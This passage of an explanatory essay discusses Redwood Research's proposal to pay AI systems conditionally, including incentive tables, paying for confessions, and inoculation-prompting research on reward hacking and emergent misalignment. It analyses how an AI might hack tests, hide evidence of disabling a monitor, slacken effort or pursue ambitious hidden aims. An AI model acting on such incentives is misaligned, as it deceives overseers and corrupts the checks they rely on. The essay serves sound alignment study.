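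Each of the two conditions on the payment brings back an incentive. Suppose the AI values the guaranteed payment at 100 points and the bonus at 5. An honest attempt passes the developers' test 40% of the time, and an undetected hack always passes. A detected hack counts as undermining the developers, so it earns nothing unless the payment is unconditional. The last column compares an honest attempt with no attempt.

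| How the AI earns 105 points | Honest attempt | Undetected hack | Detection rate needed to deter hacking | Gain from trying honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All for passing the test | 42 | 105 | 60% | 42 |
| 100 unless caught, and 5 for passing | 102 | 105 | About 3% | 2 |
| All unless caught | 105 | 105 | None | 0 |
| All with no conditions | 105 | 105 | None | 0 |

The bonus gives the AI a 3-point incentive to hack that an unconditional payment would not. This is far less than the 63 points the AI could gain if everything depended on the test, and catching about 3% of hacks is enough to cancel the incentive. But if the AI loses only the bonus when it is caught, developers again need to catch 60% of hacks.

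Paying an AI only if it doesn't undermine its developers gives it a reason to behave, which an unconditional payment would not. But the condition also gives an AI that has already misbehaved a reason to hide the evidence. If there is a 10% chance that developers will find out, hiding the evidence is worth about 10 points. An AI that disabled a monitor by accident has the same reason to keep quiet if it expects the developers to think it was deliberate.

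The last column shows why the AI might stop trying hard. With the small bonus, an honest attempt adds only 2 points on average, so an AI that dislikes long tasks may give up early. Redwood Research acknowledges this risk and suggests measuring it before wide use. A little more training might restore the effort, but it could also leave the AI dissatisfied with payments that used to be enough. The proposal is to drop the bonus if the AI mostly wants to help anyway, so that the quality of its work no longer depends on what developers can check.

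A more serious risk is that the AI also has ambitious aims that no small payment can satisfy. Redwood Research imagines an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once the easy ones are satisfied, the ambitious ones drive most of its behavior, though the fear of losing the payment still restrains it. The proposal also offers little protection against a system powerful enough to be almost sure of success.

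No one has properly tested the proposal. Redwood Research reports a few informal conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which generally denied having such preferences. In one, the model chose a guaranteed $50 donation to charity over a 90% chance of something else worth up to $50. The offer was badly designed, since the donation was at least as good as the alternative. Even a well-designed offer would have left it unclear whether the model was hiding a preference or had none.

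### Paying for confessions

Developers can satisfy an unwanted aim only if they know about it, so the proposal depends on the AI revealing what it wants. One objection is that rewarding an AI for confessing to misalignment could encourage it to become misaligned. If admitting to an unwanted aim earns 5 points and truthfully denying one earns nothing, an AI with no such aim can gain 5 points by inventing one. If these points also count as reward in training, training will favour models that confess to unwanted aims, and perhaps models that have them. Paying farmers only for improving their fields creates a similar problem.

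Part of the answer is to keep the reward for confessing out of training. If the reward is never used to update the model in use, it cannot make that model more likely to confess, or to acquire an aim worth confessing. This works less well for later models, which may learn from published accounts that confessions are rewarded.

Developers could also pay an AI the same amount whether it reports an aim or denies having one. The AI would then earn nothing extra by inventing an aim, but it would also earn nothing extra by admitting a real one, and it may expect to lose trust or be withdrawn from use if it does. Redwood Research replies that even after withdrawing the model, developers can satisfy many aims that cost little.

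Developers who offer an AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble don't need a separate prize for confessing, because they watch what it chooses. But an AI that understands the method could refuse reasonable offers to get larger ones later. The method avoids this only if the AI cares about each task separately, because refusing would then lose it something now and gain it nothing it values. Redwood Research assumes this kind of AI and admits that the method would not work for one with a lasting aim, such as having developers store its weights (the numbers that make up the model) permanently.

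### Inoculation prompting

Designers can also leave the reward unchanged and change what the model learns from it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then train the model as usual. They remove the instruction when people use the model.

In a simple case, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included no instruction, the model learned both habits. When they began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

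Their explanation is that training changes a model more when an example surprises it. Suppose the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it. A common measure of surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is about 4.6 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. With the instruction, the model has little left to learn about answering in Spanish, so its behavior without the instruction changes less.

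The same method helps with a more serious problem called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Models trained to write insecure code, for example, may also express hostility to humans. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this wider effect, but the models still wrote insecure code even without the instruction. An instruction that mentioned writing code but not the flaws in it did not help.

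Developers have applied the idea to reward hacking by using "inoculation prompts", which tell a model during training that hacking is acceptable. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tells the model to hack whenever it can, because hacks help the developers find weaknesses in their tests. In Countdown-Code, penalties reduced hacking during training. Khalifa and colleagues found that two models given an inoculation prompt hacked nearly all the time during training, but almost stopped once the prompt was removed.

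The incentive to hack therefore remains during training, and the model responds to it. When the method works, it is because the model learns to connect hacking with the instruction. Farm policy has no close equivalent, because farmers' aims do not come from subsidies.

But training may link the bad behaviour to more than the exact instruction. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but could misbehave again when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if the prompt was harmless or had the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues had earlier noticed that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could bring back the wider misalignment.

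Training on the model's own answers, or on answers that included reasoning, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. These experiments trained the model to imitate small sets of examples, so they don't show how strong the effect is in reinforcement learning. This matters in practice because, according to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of its production models.

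Ordinary safety tests can miss this kind of misbehaviour. In a related experiment without inoculation, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 1% of standard questions, but to 25% of the same questions when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code. A developer who uses inoculation prompting therefore needs to test the model with prompts that resemble the training instructions, including ones that tell it to behave well.
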